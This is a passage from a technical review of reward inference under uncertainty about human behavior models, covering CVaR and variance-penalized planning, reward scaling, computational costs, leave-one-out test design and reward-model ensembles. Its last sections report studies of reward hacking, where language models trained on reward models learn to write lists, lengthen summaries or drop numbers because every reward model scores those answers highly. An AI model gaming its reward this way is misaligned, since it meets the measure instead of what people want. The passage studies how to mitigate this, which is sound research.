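Three preferences were too few to show whether the robot should collect trash or stay in the white area. Under the mean reward, staying there scored about as well as collecting trash. But many of the sampled rewards gave the white area a negative value, so a cautious robot couldn't count on being rewarded for staying there. Collecting trash was safer, so in this case the cautious policy was the more active one.

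In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and none of five other methods scored above 1.7. For Boxing and the trash task, Javed and colleagues report results only for the best value of λ, so a user who has to choose λ in advance should expect smaller gains. The arm and Boxing results come from only three training runs each. Still, these results are the best evidence that hedging over rewards can improve actual behavior, since the tasks had a known goal to score against. The uncertainty came from scarce data, not from a biased person, so the results don't show that CVaR would help when a person gives in to temptation.

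### Penalizing variance

Some planners subtract a penalty for variance from the mean. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, does this for each state, using

mean reward − c × variance of the reward over the posterior,

with a fixed coefficient c. The agent also asks a person about new environments, so it can become less cautious as it learns.

The rule is simple, but it penalizes rewards above the mean as much as rewards below it. Suppose one lunch is worth 4 to everyone, and another is worth 4 to a salad lover and 14 to a cake lover. If the person is equally likely to be either and c = 0.5, the second lunch scores 9 − 0.5 × 25 = −3.5 and the first scores 4. The planner therefore picks the first, even though the second is never worse. CVaR never prefers an option that is worse or equal under every reward. The right c also depends on the units, because doubling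 all rewards doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

### Putting the rewards on one scale

Taking an average or a worst case across behavior models makes sense only if one unit of reward means the same under each model. Choices alone don't ensure this, because multiplying a Boltzmann-rational person's rewards by a constant has the same effect on their choices as multiplying β by that constant.

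The scale can nevertheless determine the decision. The table shows the expected values after four lunches, when the probability of "prefers cake" is 0.52.

| Scale | Cake | Salad | Platter | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.42 | 4.79 | 5.04 | Platter |
| Salad lover's values doubled | −4.37 | 9.58 | 6.96 | Salad |
| Cake lover's values multiplied by 4 | 16.06 | 4.79 | 14.42 | Cake |

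Neither change affects what a cake lover or a salad lover would want, but either can alter the assistant's choice. Scaling up the salad lover's rewards by 9 percent is enough to switch the choice from the platter to salad. Scaling up one person's rewards has much the same effect as making that person more probable.

The maximin and CVaR choices also depend on the zero point. Adding 10 to all of the cake lover's values doesn't change the choice based on the mean, because every option gains the same amount. But salad's worst value rises from 0 to 10 while the platter's stays at 4, so the maximin choice becomes salad.

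Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered this problem when planning for the worst reward. If an action's features are all zero, its reward is zero under every candidate, and the robot will choose it unless another action is better under all of them. They therefore measured rewards relative to a reference, trying the starting state, the average features from training, and a quantity that reflects how much reward is available overall. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

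Researchers usually fix the scale by convention. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues make all rewards nonnegative and have them sum to 1, and anyone who uses another scale must also rescale the declared shortfalls. In their centroid paper, Lazzati and Metelli explain that worst-case regret needs a limit on the reward's scale because otherwise the adversary could multiply a compatible reward by any number and make every policy's regret infinite. They add that it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces.

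A convention for numbering features can also settle a trade-off without anyone intending it. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, the features for avoiding collisions and staying on the road are at most 1/2, and the feature for speed is at least 1/2. When there is no demonstrator, the adversary therefore never gains by putting weight on speed. Safety comes first, which is good, but this results from how Syed and Schapire numbered the features.

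Scaling each reward to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best can make the choice depend on an option nobody would order. In the lunch example, this scaling still leads to the platter after four lunches. But if the menu also has spoiled fish, worth −90 to a cake lover and at least as much as cake to a salad lover, the cake lover's other scaled values all fall between 0.9 and 1. Salad then has the highest expected value, at 0.95 compared with 0.84 for the platter.

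A better anchor is something with the same value whichever behavior model is right, such as a small sum of money. If a cake lover would pay $5 to swap salad for cake, and a salad lover would pay $10 to swap cake for salad, the gaps of 10 and 20 in the original table are on a common scale, with 2 points to the dollar. The researcher needs evidence for these amounts beyond the lunches. Offers of payment are also behavior, so asking a week ahead would be safer than asking at the counter, where temptation could change the answer.

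## What each method costs to compute

Most of the computation in reward inference goes to planning. To judge how well a candidate reward explains someone's behavior, the learner usually has to work out how a person with that reward would act. A learner that hedges has to do this for more candidates, so the computation it needs depends mainly on how many planning problems it solves and how hard each one is.

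### Trying every pair

The simplest way to compute a joint posterior is enumeration, which evaluates every pair of reward and behavior model. Each environment then requires

rewards × types of behavior model × parameter settings per type

planning problems. With the 64 rewards that Chan and colleagues used, eight types of bias and five strengths of each, this is 2,560. That is manageable in a small environment. With 100 states and four actions, repeating the Bellman update 100 times means evaluating 40,000 state-action pairs, so all 2,560 problems take about 100 million evaluations. The results don't depend on the demonstrations, so the learner can store them and reuse them for everyone it observes in that environment.

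Some parameter settings add almost no computation. If noise affects only the final choice between actions, the values Q* are the same for every β, so the learner needs to plan only once. To model someone who looks h steps ahead, the learner stops the Bellman update after h rounds, so one run of ten rounds covers every horizon from one to ten.

The number of rewards is a bigger problem. If the reward has d features and the learner tries g values for each weight, there are g^d rewards. With five values per weight, three features give 125 rewards, but ten features give almost 10 million. Solving for each of those rewards under 40 behavior models takes about 390 million planning problems. Combining biases also multiplies the number of planning problems. With the 390,625 combinations counted earlier, even 64 rewards require 25 million.

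### Sampling with a planner in the loop

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler doesn't need a full list of rewards. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which wanders through the possible rewards and visits each one about as often as its posterior probability warrants. At each step, the sampler

1. proposes a small random change to the current reward,
2. solves the planning problem for the new reward to get its likelihood,
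3. moves there with probability min(1, new posterior / current posterior), and otherwise stays.

Each proposal requires solving one planning problem. More features usually require a longer chain, but the computation no longer has to grow as g^d.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) reports timings for a small problem. The learner receives 20 walks by two kinds of expert through a grid of 100 cells. It has to infer how many kinds there are, which walks belong together and how each kind weights 16 features. A run of 500 rounds took 134 seconds and grouped all the walks correctly. Enumerating the possible rewards, with five values per feature, would have meant checking about 150 billion of them.

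Using eight parallel workers cut the time for 100 rounds from 41 seconds to 8.6, but the grouping score fell from 0.80 to 0.14, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute the drop to the step that merges the workers' results, which treats two copies of a group as different groups if their weights differ even slightly. They expect that updating all the weights in one process would fix this.

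A more serious problem for hedging is that a chain can get stuck. In the lunch example with three behavior models, the careless cake lover and the tempted salad lover are equally probable after 40 lunches. If each step changes either the reward or the behavior model, but never both, the chain can only get from one explanation to the other through a pair of reward and model that fits much worse. The easiest route from the careless cake lover goes through Model B's cake lover, and the chain accepts that step about once in 8,000 tries. With 400 lunches of data, the chance falls to about 1 in 10³⁹. The chain then stays with whichever explanation it found first, and the learner reports near-certainty about the person's preference when cake and salad are equally likely.

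Proposing a new reward and a new behavior model together would avoid this trap. Starting several chains from different behavior models and checking that they agree also helps. Katupilla and Lakshminath saw a milder version of the problem, in which the chain still had three groups after 300 rounds and needed more to find the correct two.

### Avoiding the planner

In complex tasks, solving even one planning problem can take hours. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman et al., 2020) reports that standard Bayesian IRL would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor to produce a single posterior sample for an Atari game. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century. The paper's method, Bayesian REX, produced that many in about five minutes on a laptop.

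The method learns from rankings of demonstrations. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers one demonstration to another depends only on the total reward of each, so the learner doesn't have to work out how anyone would act. The method first trains a neural network that summarizes each game screen in 64 numbers, then freezes the network and adds up these numbers over each demonstration. To test a proposed reward, it multiplies each demonstration's 64 totals by 64 weights, which takes 768 multiplications for 12 demonstrations. If the whole network could change, every proposal would require running it again on every screen.

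Policies trained on the average inferred reward scored higher than the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested. The main drawback is that someone has to rank the demonstrations. In small grid worlds with more than five optimal demonstrations and no human rankings, standard Bayesian IRL did significantly better. Another limitation is that the features are frozen, so no sampled reward can depend on anything the 64 numbers leave out.

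Hedging would take little compute with this method. The behavior model here describes how people compare demonstrations, and replacing it changes only the last step of the calculation. A library of 40 such models would take roughly 40 runs of five minutes, or a little over three hours. The library could cover raters who pay uneven attention, like those Xing describes, but not biases in how the demonstrators planned.

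Another way to avoid the planner is to propose values and derive the reward from them. Going from a reward to Q* requires planning, but the other direction takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state).

If an action has a value of 10, the best next action is worth 8 on average and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the reward is 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combined this way of computing rewards from values with MCMC. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the resulting sampler generally scales better than one that runs a planner, but found it unsuitable for one of the paper's two kinds of grid.

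*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also replaces the sampling. It trains a neural network to output a normal distribution over the Q-values, which gives an approximate posterior over rewards. In 2026 it became the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, in two Atari games. The method trains the posterior only in situations for which it has data.

The shortcut also depends on the behavior model. For someone with a different discount factor, the learner only has to change γ. But someone who discounts hyperbolically values the same action differently at different delays, so the one-step formula no longer applies.

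### Solving the feature-matching game

To solve the worst-case game over demonstrators with the same feature counts without listing every deterministic policy, Chen and colleagues used the double oracle algorithm:

1. Start with a few policies for each player.
2. Solve the game restricted to these policies.
3. Find each player's best reply to the other's mixture, which is a planning problem, and add it to the list.
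4. Stop when neither player can gain from a new policy.

The learner repeats this whenever it adjusts the reward weights. The algorithm is fast if the solution mixes only a few policies, but Bashiri and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this. In the worst case, the number of policies it must add grows exponentially with the number of states and time steps. Their version uses state and action frequencies, and its number of variables grows only in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps.

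They timed both algorithms on grid navigation problems:

| Problem size | Frequencies (seconds) | Double oracle (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.6 | 30.1 | 19 |
| 1,024 | 6.0 | 141.1 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 98.6 | 608.1 | 6 |
| 5,500 | 881 | 4,970 | 6 |

Both algorithms reached almost the same solution. The newer one was always faster, but its lead shrank on the larger grids. From size 2,000 to 5,500, both running times grew eight- or ninefold, so the older algorithm's exponential worst case didn't appear in this test. The newer algorithm's guarantee would matter more in problems where the solution has to mix many policies.

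### Two objectives that are too hard to optimize directly

Some of the most natural objectives are NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. One is the predictability loss (see the section on Wasserstein balls), which measures how far the person's choice is from the one a candidate reward predicts.

The difficulty is that predictions can jump. Suppose cake is worth c and salad 1 − c, and the person picks cake. For any c below one half, the predicted choice is salad:

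| Value of cake, c | Predictability loss | Suboptimality loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0 |

The predictability loss is the same at 0.10 and 0.49, so it doesn't show whether a search is moving in the right direction. With many observations and many products, the loss jumps in different places, and the learner may have to check a huge number of combinations. The suboptimality loss falls steadily and is convex in the reward weights, so standard software can minimize it. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues compare replacing the predictability loss with the suboptimality loss to classification, where researchers also minimize a convex loss instead of the number of errors.

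For linear rewards, the Wasserstein-ball problem is a single convex program if the learner knows that more of each product is better. If each of n products could be good or bad, the learner has to solve 2n programs and keep the best answer. Choosing the radius by five-fold cross-validation over eight candidates takes 40 fits plus a final one, and each fit repeats all 2n programs. For ten products, the total is 820 programs.

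Value at risk, the outcome at the edge of the worst tail, is also NP-hard to optimize. A policy with the best value at risk at 5 percent can do arbitrarily badly under 5 percent of the rewards, so the planner has to choose which rewards to ignore. There are about 75 million ways to choose five of 100 equally likely rewards, and about 10¹⁷¹ ways to choose 100 of 2,000. CVaR removes this choice because the rewards in the tail still count.

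### The price of planning for the tail

The linear program for CVaR has one variable for each state-action pair, one for each sampled reward and one for the cutoff where the tail begins. Brown and colleagues solved it for a grid of 3,600 states in an average of 119 seconds on a laptop. They report that problems with thousands of states take at most a few hundred seconds.

These times don't include finding the posterior. The experiment with a demonstration used MCMC with a planner in the loop to draw 2,000 rewards after discarding the first 500 samples. This required solving more than 2,500 planning problems before the linear program could start. In a large environment, inferring the rewards will probably take much more computation than planning cautiously over them.

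The policy-gradient version by Javed and colleagues also handles continuous tasks with unknown dynamics, but it does not guarantee finding the best policy for the sampled rewards. It improves a neural network in small steps, using returns estimated from a limited number of recordings. The CVaR objective also has kinks where a reward enters or leaves the tail, so the method follows an approximate slope. They suspect these kinks cause the instability near λ = 0, but a smoother measure of risk gave similar results.

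Scoring each recording under every sampled reward takes little compute if the rewards are linear in k features, because the learner can sum the recording's features once and multiply the totals by each set of weights. With 200,000 rewards and k = 64, that is about 13 million multiplications per recording.

### How far each method has scaled

| Method | What it has to solve | How the work grows | Large demonstrated case |
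|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | One planning problem per pair | g^d × number of behavior models | Small grid worlds |
| MCMC with a planner | One planning problem per proposal | Length of chain × cost of planning | 100 states, 16 features |
| Inference over Q-values | Training one neural network | Size of network and dataset | Two Atari games from pixels |
| Inference from rankings | A few multiplications per proposal | Demonstrations × features | Five Atari games, 200,000 samples |
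| Feature-matching game, double oracle | A growing matrix game | Exponential in the worst case | Size 5,500 in 4,970 seconds |
| Feature-matching game, frequencies | A convex problem | Variables: states × actions × steps | Size 5,500 in 881 seconds |
| Wasserstein ball, linear rewards | One or 2n convex programs | Polynomial in observations and products | 50 numbers per signal and per response, 10 observations |
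| CVaR, linear program | One linear program | Polynomial in states, actions and rewards | 3,600 states in 119 seconds |
| CVaR, policy gradient | Many small policy updates | Recordings × sampled rewards | Robot arm, Atari Boxing |

The Atari results for inferring rewards all use a single behavior model, as does the Google Maps system, which returns only one reward. Joint inference over several kinds of bias has been limited to much smaller problems, mainly because each additional bias needs its own planning.

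A learner can reduce this computation by planning less thoroughly. When Zandonati and colleagues score a candidate explanation of a demonstration, they limit the planner to 5 candidate plans and 20 iterations, compared with 10 and 100 when the robot plans its own actions. This makes sense when the learner has to score many explanations, but it can distort the inference. If a person found a clever plan that the limited planner missed, their behavior may look less rational than it was.

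Candidate models can also share some of the planning. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies tasks that share a small set of basis functions, and plans once per basis function instead of once per task, as the exact method does. With four basis functions, the exact method took 1.1 times as long as this approximation for five tasks and 1.8 to 1.9 times as long for eight. The approximation lost little accuracy. Each method did better in five of 12 comparisons, and the other two showed no clear difference. A library of behavior models could save time in the same way if a few shared components could approximate every model's policy. That seems plausible for different strengths of one bias, but less so for biases as different as temptation and false beliefs.

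## Testing whether hedging prevents badly wrong conclusions

To find out whether hedging prevents badly wrong conclusions, a researcher has to try it on people whose behavior none of the candidate models describes. A leave-one-out test with simulated people could go as follows:

1. Choose a set of environments, a set of rewards and a library with several types of bias, such as the eight in Chan and colleagues' catalogue.
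2. Simulate people who have one of these biases, with many different rewards and several strengths of the bias.
3. Remove every candidate with that type of bias from the library.
4. Give the same records of behavior to every method, and let each method choose a policy.
5. Score the policies by the true rewards.
6. Put the bias back and repeat the test with the next one.

The test should compare at least six methods: a single Boltzmann model, the average over the remaining candidates, that same average widened (for example, by bagging), a robust method such as maximin, the true behavior model, and the prior alone. The true model shows how much a learner could have inferred from the records. The prior alone shows how well a learner would do if it ignored the records, so any method that does worse than the prior is harmful.

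The main measure is regret. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, put it on a convenient scale:

regret = 1 − (learner's return − random policy's return) / (best possible return − random policy's return).

A perfect policy scores 0, a random one scores 1, and a policy that works against the person can score above 1. Since a low average can hide a few very bad results, the researcher should also report the worst regret across people and how often a method is confident and wrong. A method can reasonably be counted as confident and wrong if it gives the true reward a probability below 5 percent, or, if it returns a set of rewards, when that set excludes the true one.

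Some details could spoil the test. If the researcher removes short planning horizons but keeps low discount factors, the library still contains a bias similar to the missing one, so a stricter version would remove both. The researcher also has to choose settings such as the tempering exponent or the size of the tail without looking at the people with the missing bias. And the test needs many people, because a method that makes no confident errors on 100 people could still have a confident error rate of about 3 percent.

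The records should also vary in length. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves an error bound for an expert whose behavior fits a slightly wrong reward. One part of the bound shrinks with more demonstrations, while the other stays constant. A method that looks good after ten demonstrations may therefore look much worse after a thousand, because a correct model would have kept improving.

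### Running the test on four people

The lunch example is small enough to work through by hand. The full library contains models of noisy choice (Model A), temptation (Model B) and carelessness (Model C). One round removes the temptation model and tests two tempted people, and the other removes the carelessness model and tests two careless people. Each person eats 40 lunches in exactly the proportions their own model predicts. The assistant then orders cake, salad or the platter, with the same values as in the section on planning. The table gives the regret in the same units as these values, without rescaling.

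| Method | Tempted cake lover | Tempted salad lover | Careless cake lover | Careless salad lover | Average | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model alone (Model A) | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Average of the two remaining models | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 2 of 4 |
| The same average with bagging (16 lunches) | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 1 of 4 |
| Maximin over single lunches | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 of 4 |
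| True model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Prior alone | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 of 4 |

Under the prior alone, salad and the platter have the same expected value, and the table assumes that the assistant orders the platter. Ordering salad would give the same average regret but a worst regret of 10.

This example shows why one measure isn't enough to compare the methods. The Boltzmann model, maximin and the prior all have an average regret of 5, but their worst regrets are 20, 6 and 6. Maximin keeps its worst regret low here only by ignoring the lunches, so it does no better than the prior. In a larger problem, the observed behavior would usually rule out some rewards, and maximin could then beat the prior. The example can't show which method is best, because the four people are invented and a different four would change the ranking.

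### Why the true model has to be missing

Suppose the researcher forgets to remove the bias, so the library contains all three models for everyone. With no change to the method, the average regret of model averaging falls from 7.5 to 2.5, its worst regret falls from 20 to 6, and it never produces a confident wrong conclusion.

If the simulated people are drawn from the learner's own prior over rewards and behavior models, averaging has the lowest possible expected log loss, and planning for the mean reward has the lowest possible expected regret. A good result in such a test therefore mostly confirms that the code works. Many encouraging results for joint inference come from tests like this. In Rane and colleagues' mazes, for example, the learner's candidates included a walker who didn't notice the gaps.

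No published experiment seems to have compared averaging or a worst-case method with the alternatives while leaving the true bias out of the library. The closest studies each cover part of the comparison.

### Learning the behavior model from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a learner could learn a behavior model instead of choosing one. They simulated 12 kinds of people in 14-by-14 grids where seven squares had a reward or a penalty. The first six kinds were an optimal planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two planners who were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were the same people with Boltzmann noise.

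The behavior model was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. To infer a reward, the learner keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the predicted policy matches the person's. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained the network in four ways:

- on simulated optimal planners
- on simulated Boltzmann-rational planners
- on 7,000 policies from the same kind of person, with known rewards
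- on optimal planners first, and then on 8,000 policies from the same kind of person with unknown rewards, adjusting the network and the rewards together

They also tried an exact planner that assumes nearly optimal behavior. The table shows how much of the best possible reward a planner obtained with each inferred reward, averaged over the six kinds of people in each group.

| Behavior model | People without noise | People with noise | Worst of the 12 |
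|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 87% | 47% | 7% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 75% | 85% | 71% |
| Network, learned with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 79% |
| Network, learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 76% |
| Exact planner, assumes nearly optimal | 96% | 48% | 9% |

Among the networks, learning the behavior model gave the best average and the best worst case. However, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues concluded that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network was much larger than this gain. For an optimal person, the exact planner recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, compared with 86.9 percent for the network that learned from known rewards. The exact planner also beat both learned networks for all five biased people whose behavior had no noise, even though it was wrong about their biases.

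The conclusion is too strong for people whose behavior is noisy, because the exact planner often failed almost completely on them. The natural baseline would have been an exact planner that assumed Boltzmann noise, but the comparison didn't include one. It is therefore unclear whether learning the bias was worth using an approximate planner for these people.

In one extreme case, a bad reward still produced good predictions. When the researchers trained the network and the rewards together without starting from an optimal planner, the inferred reward was nearly useless, recovering 2.6 percent. Yet this version predicted the optimal person's moves in new grids with 72 percent accuracy, better than any other version. The exact planner predicted only 26 percent of those moves, perhaps partly because several moves are often equally good.

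*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids the neural planner by training a network to infer reward directly from behavior, using examples where the reward is known. On the same grid benchmark, this method recovered nearly all of the reward for every kind of person, and it did at least as well as the earlier network learned from known rewards in all 12 cases. The loss in 2019 therefore probably came from the neural planner, not from learning about biases in general.

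The method even works for behavior that isn't an attempt at the task. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching toward the goal. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true reward. Most failures occurred when the examples didn't cover all the situations a policy might explore, because the inferred reward could then be high in the wrong places.

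Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the network's output approaches the posterior mean reward. A network trained on a mixture of people would then perform a kind of model averaging without an explicit library of models. But the proof requires the test behavior to come from the same distribution as the training behavior, as it does in the experiments. Training on 11 of the benchmark's 12 kinds of people and testing on the twelfth would make it a leave-one-out test.

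### Keeping the wrong model but fitting its noise

Ghosal and colleagues come closer, because they tested a learner whose model of the person left out the true bias. They compared three learners: one that assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, one that fitted β to the person, and one that knew the person's bias exactly. To fit β, they gave the simulated person four known rewards and observed five responses to each. The learner then saw five new responses and had to infer an unknown reward from 1,000 possibilities. The task took place in a ten-by-ten grid where the reward depended on the color of the square.

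Fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted people and for people who cared too much about the most intense moment. It didn't help with optimists and pessimists. For demonstrations from people who were both short-sighted and focused on the peak, the results were:

| Learner | Regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Default β | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Fitted β | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| True bias | 0.05 | 0.10 |

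Fitting a single number closed about four fifths of the gap between the default model and the true one. This is encouraging for anyone who can't list the right biases, though the standard errors are large.

Much of the benefit comes from not overestimating how rational the person is. If someone makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, but if they make none, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any assumed β. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a low β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly reports that, with little data, its method did best when set to underestimate the expert's rationality.

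In the lunch example, calibrating β on known rewards doesn't stop the learner from mistaking temptation for a preference. Suppose a researcher pays a tempted person to choose cake in half the trials and salad in the other half. The person complies with 95 percent of the cake requests and 25 percent of the salad requests, so the best-fitting Boltzmann model assumes that people choose the option with the higher reward 60 percent of the time. After three cakes and one salad, a learner using this model gives "prefers cake" a probability of 0.69, well below Model A's 0.988. But after 30 cakes and 10 salads, the probability is 0.9997, so the learner is almost certain that a person who prefers salad prefers cake.

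Ghosal and colleagues found a related problem in their simulations. Under some strong biases, every candidate reward fitted the behavior about equally well, so the right one couldn't be identified even with the best β. The fits were all poor under extreme optimism but good under extreme short-sightedness.

They also tested the method on seven people who played the grid game with known rewards. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The game ran at six steps per second with slippery controls, so demonstrations were hard to give. The researchers fitted β on four rewards and tested it on the fifth. Compared with the default, fitting β significantly improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The improvement was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to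 request (p = 0.0001). There were only 35 trials, and the five from each person aren't independent, so these p-values probably overstate the evidence.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the assumed rationality, β, from one response to the next instead of fitting one β to all of a person's feedback, because a particular answer may trigger a bias that others don't. This could in principle help with temptation, but the learner would have to identify which choices are tempting in order to give less weight to a choice between cake and salad than to a choice between two salads.

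### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models have tried a different kind of hedge on a larger scale. They train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train the language model or to pick the best of many generated answers. Either method can favor answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble hedges against this by combining the scores of several reward models, so that an answer has to score well on more than one of them.

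Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a large reward model standing in for the true reward. It labeled pairs of answers, and in one condition the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five smaller reward models on the same labels, with different random seeds, and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

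When used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles reached a true reward about 30 percent higher than a single model's when no labels were flipped, and up to 75 percent higher when some were. The two cautious rules prevented the true reward from falling as the search went on, but taking the mean did not when labels were flipped. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which made the final result noticeably worse.

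These results are very good, but the flipped labels were random mistakes, and no rater had a systematic bias. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks and found smaller gains. They compared ensembles whose members differed only in the seed of the final training with ensembles whose members also had separate pretraining. In one task, the language model had to summarize online posts, and a larger reward model judged whether the chosen summary was better than an ordinary one:

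| Reward model | Share of summaries judged better |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble, separate pretraining | 90% |

Even the more varied ensembles didn't stop reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with 8 percent in the human data. A summarization model trained for quality doubled the length of its summaries and copied more from the original post. One trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. All the members of each ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining them didn't help.

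Two 2026 papers explain the pattern mathematically. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the trained language model approaches the one that the members' average reward would produce. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members. The limiting model is the one the developers wanted if the members' errors average out to zero, but if the members share an error, enlarging the ensemble makes the result more reliably wrong.

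Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, quantify the overlap. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5σ². In one test, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The judges' own scores also provably can't reveal a shared error. If every judge gives lists one point too many, the scores are exactly what they would be if lists really were one point better. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as checking whether the answers are correct.

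They then used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. Picking the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems, although about 37 percent had at least one correct answer among the 32. Ensembles beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points on average. Using the lowest of the five scores, penalizing disagreement and two more elaborate weightings were not clearly better than the plain mean. The answers came from a small model that rarely solved the problems, so the test had little power to distinguish between these ways of combining scores.

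*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that using several evaluators instead of one made the reward smoother. But when training continued past an initial improvement, the ensemble's reward kept rising while the language model's accuracy on school math problems fell.

### Ensembles compared with a library

The members of a typical reward-model ensemble all use the Bradley–Terry behavior model and learn from the same comparisons. They differ in their random starting points, so they disagree mostly about how to extend their judgments to unfamiliar answers. If raters prefer long answers out of habit, every member learns that long answers are good. In the lunch example, such an ensemble would be like five copies of Model A, all inferring that the tempted salad lover prefers cake.

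A library of behavior models contains different explanations of the same choices. For example, raters could choose long answers because they prefer them under one model, and because they skim under another. Such models can lead to different conclusions about what people want even with unlimited data. This is unlikely for ensemble members that differ only in their random seeds, so the failures of ensembles are not direct evidence against model averaging.

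But the models in a library can also share an error. In the four-person test, removing the temptation model left two models that both inferred a preference for cake from the tempted salad lover's lunches. Averaging them was no better than using either one alone, and because they agreed, there was no sign that the inference was wrong. When only the carelessness model was missing, the remaining models did disagree about the careless cake lover. A leave-one-out test should therefore record whether the remaining candidates agree, because a cautious planner can respond to an error only when they disagree.
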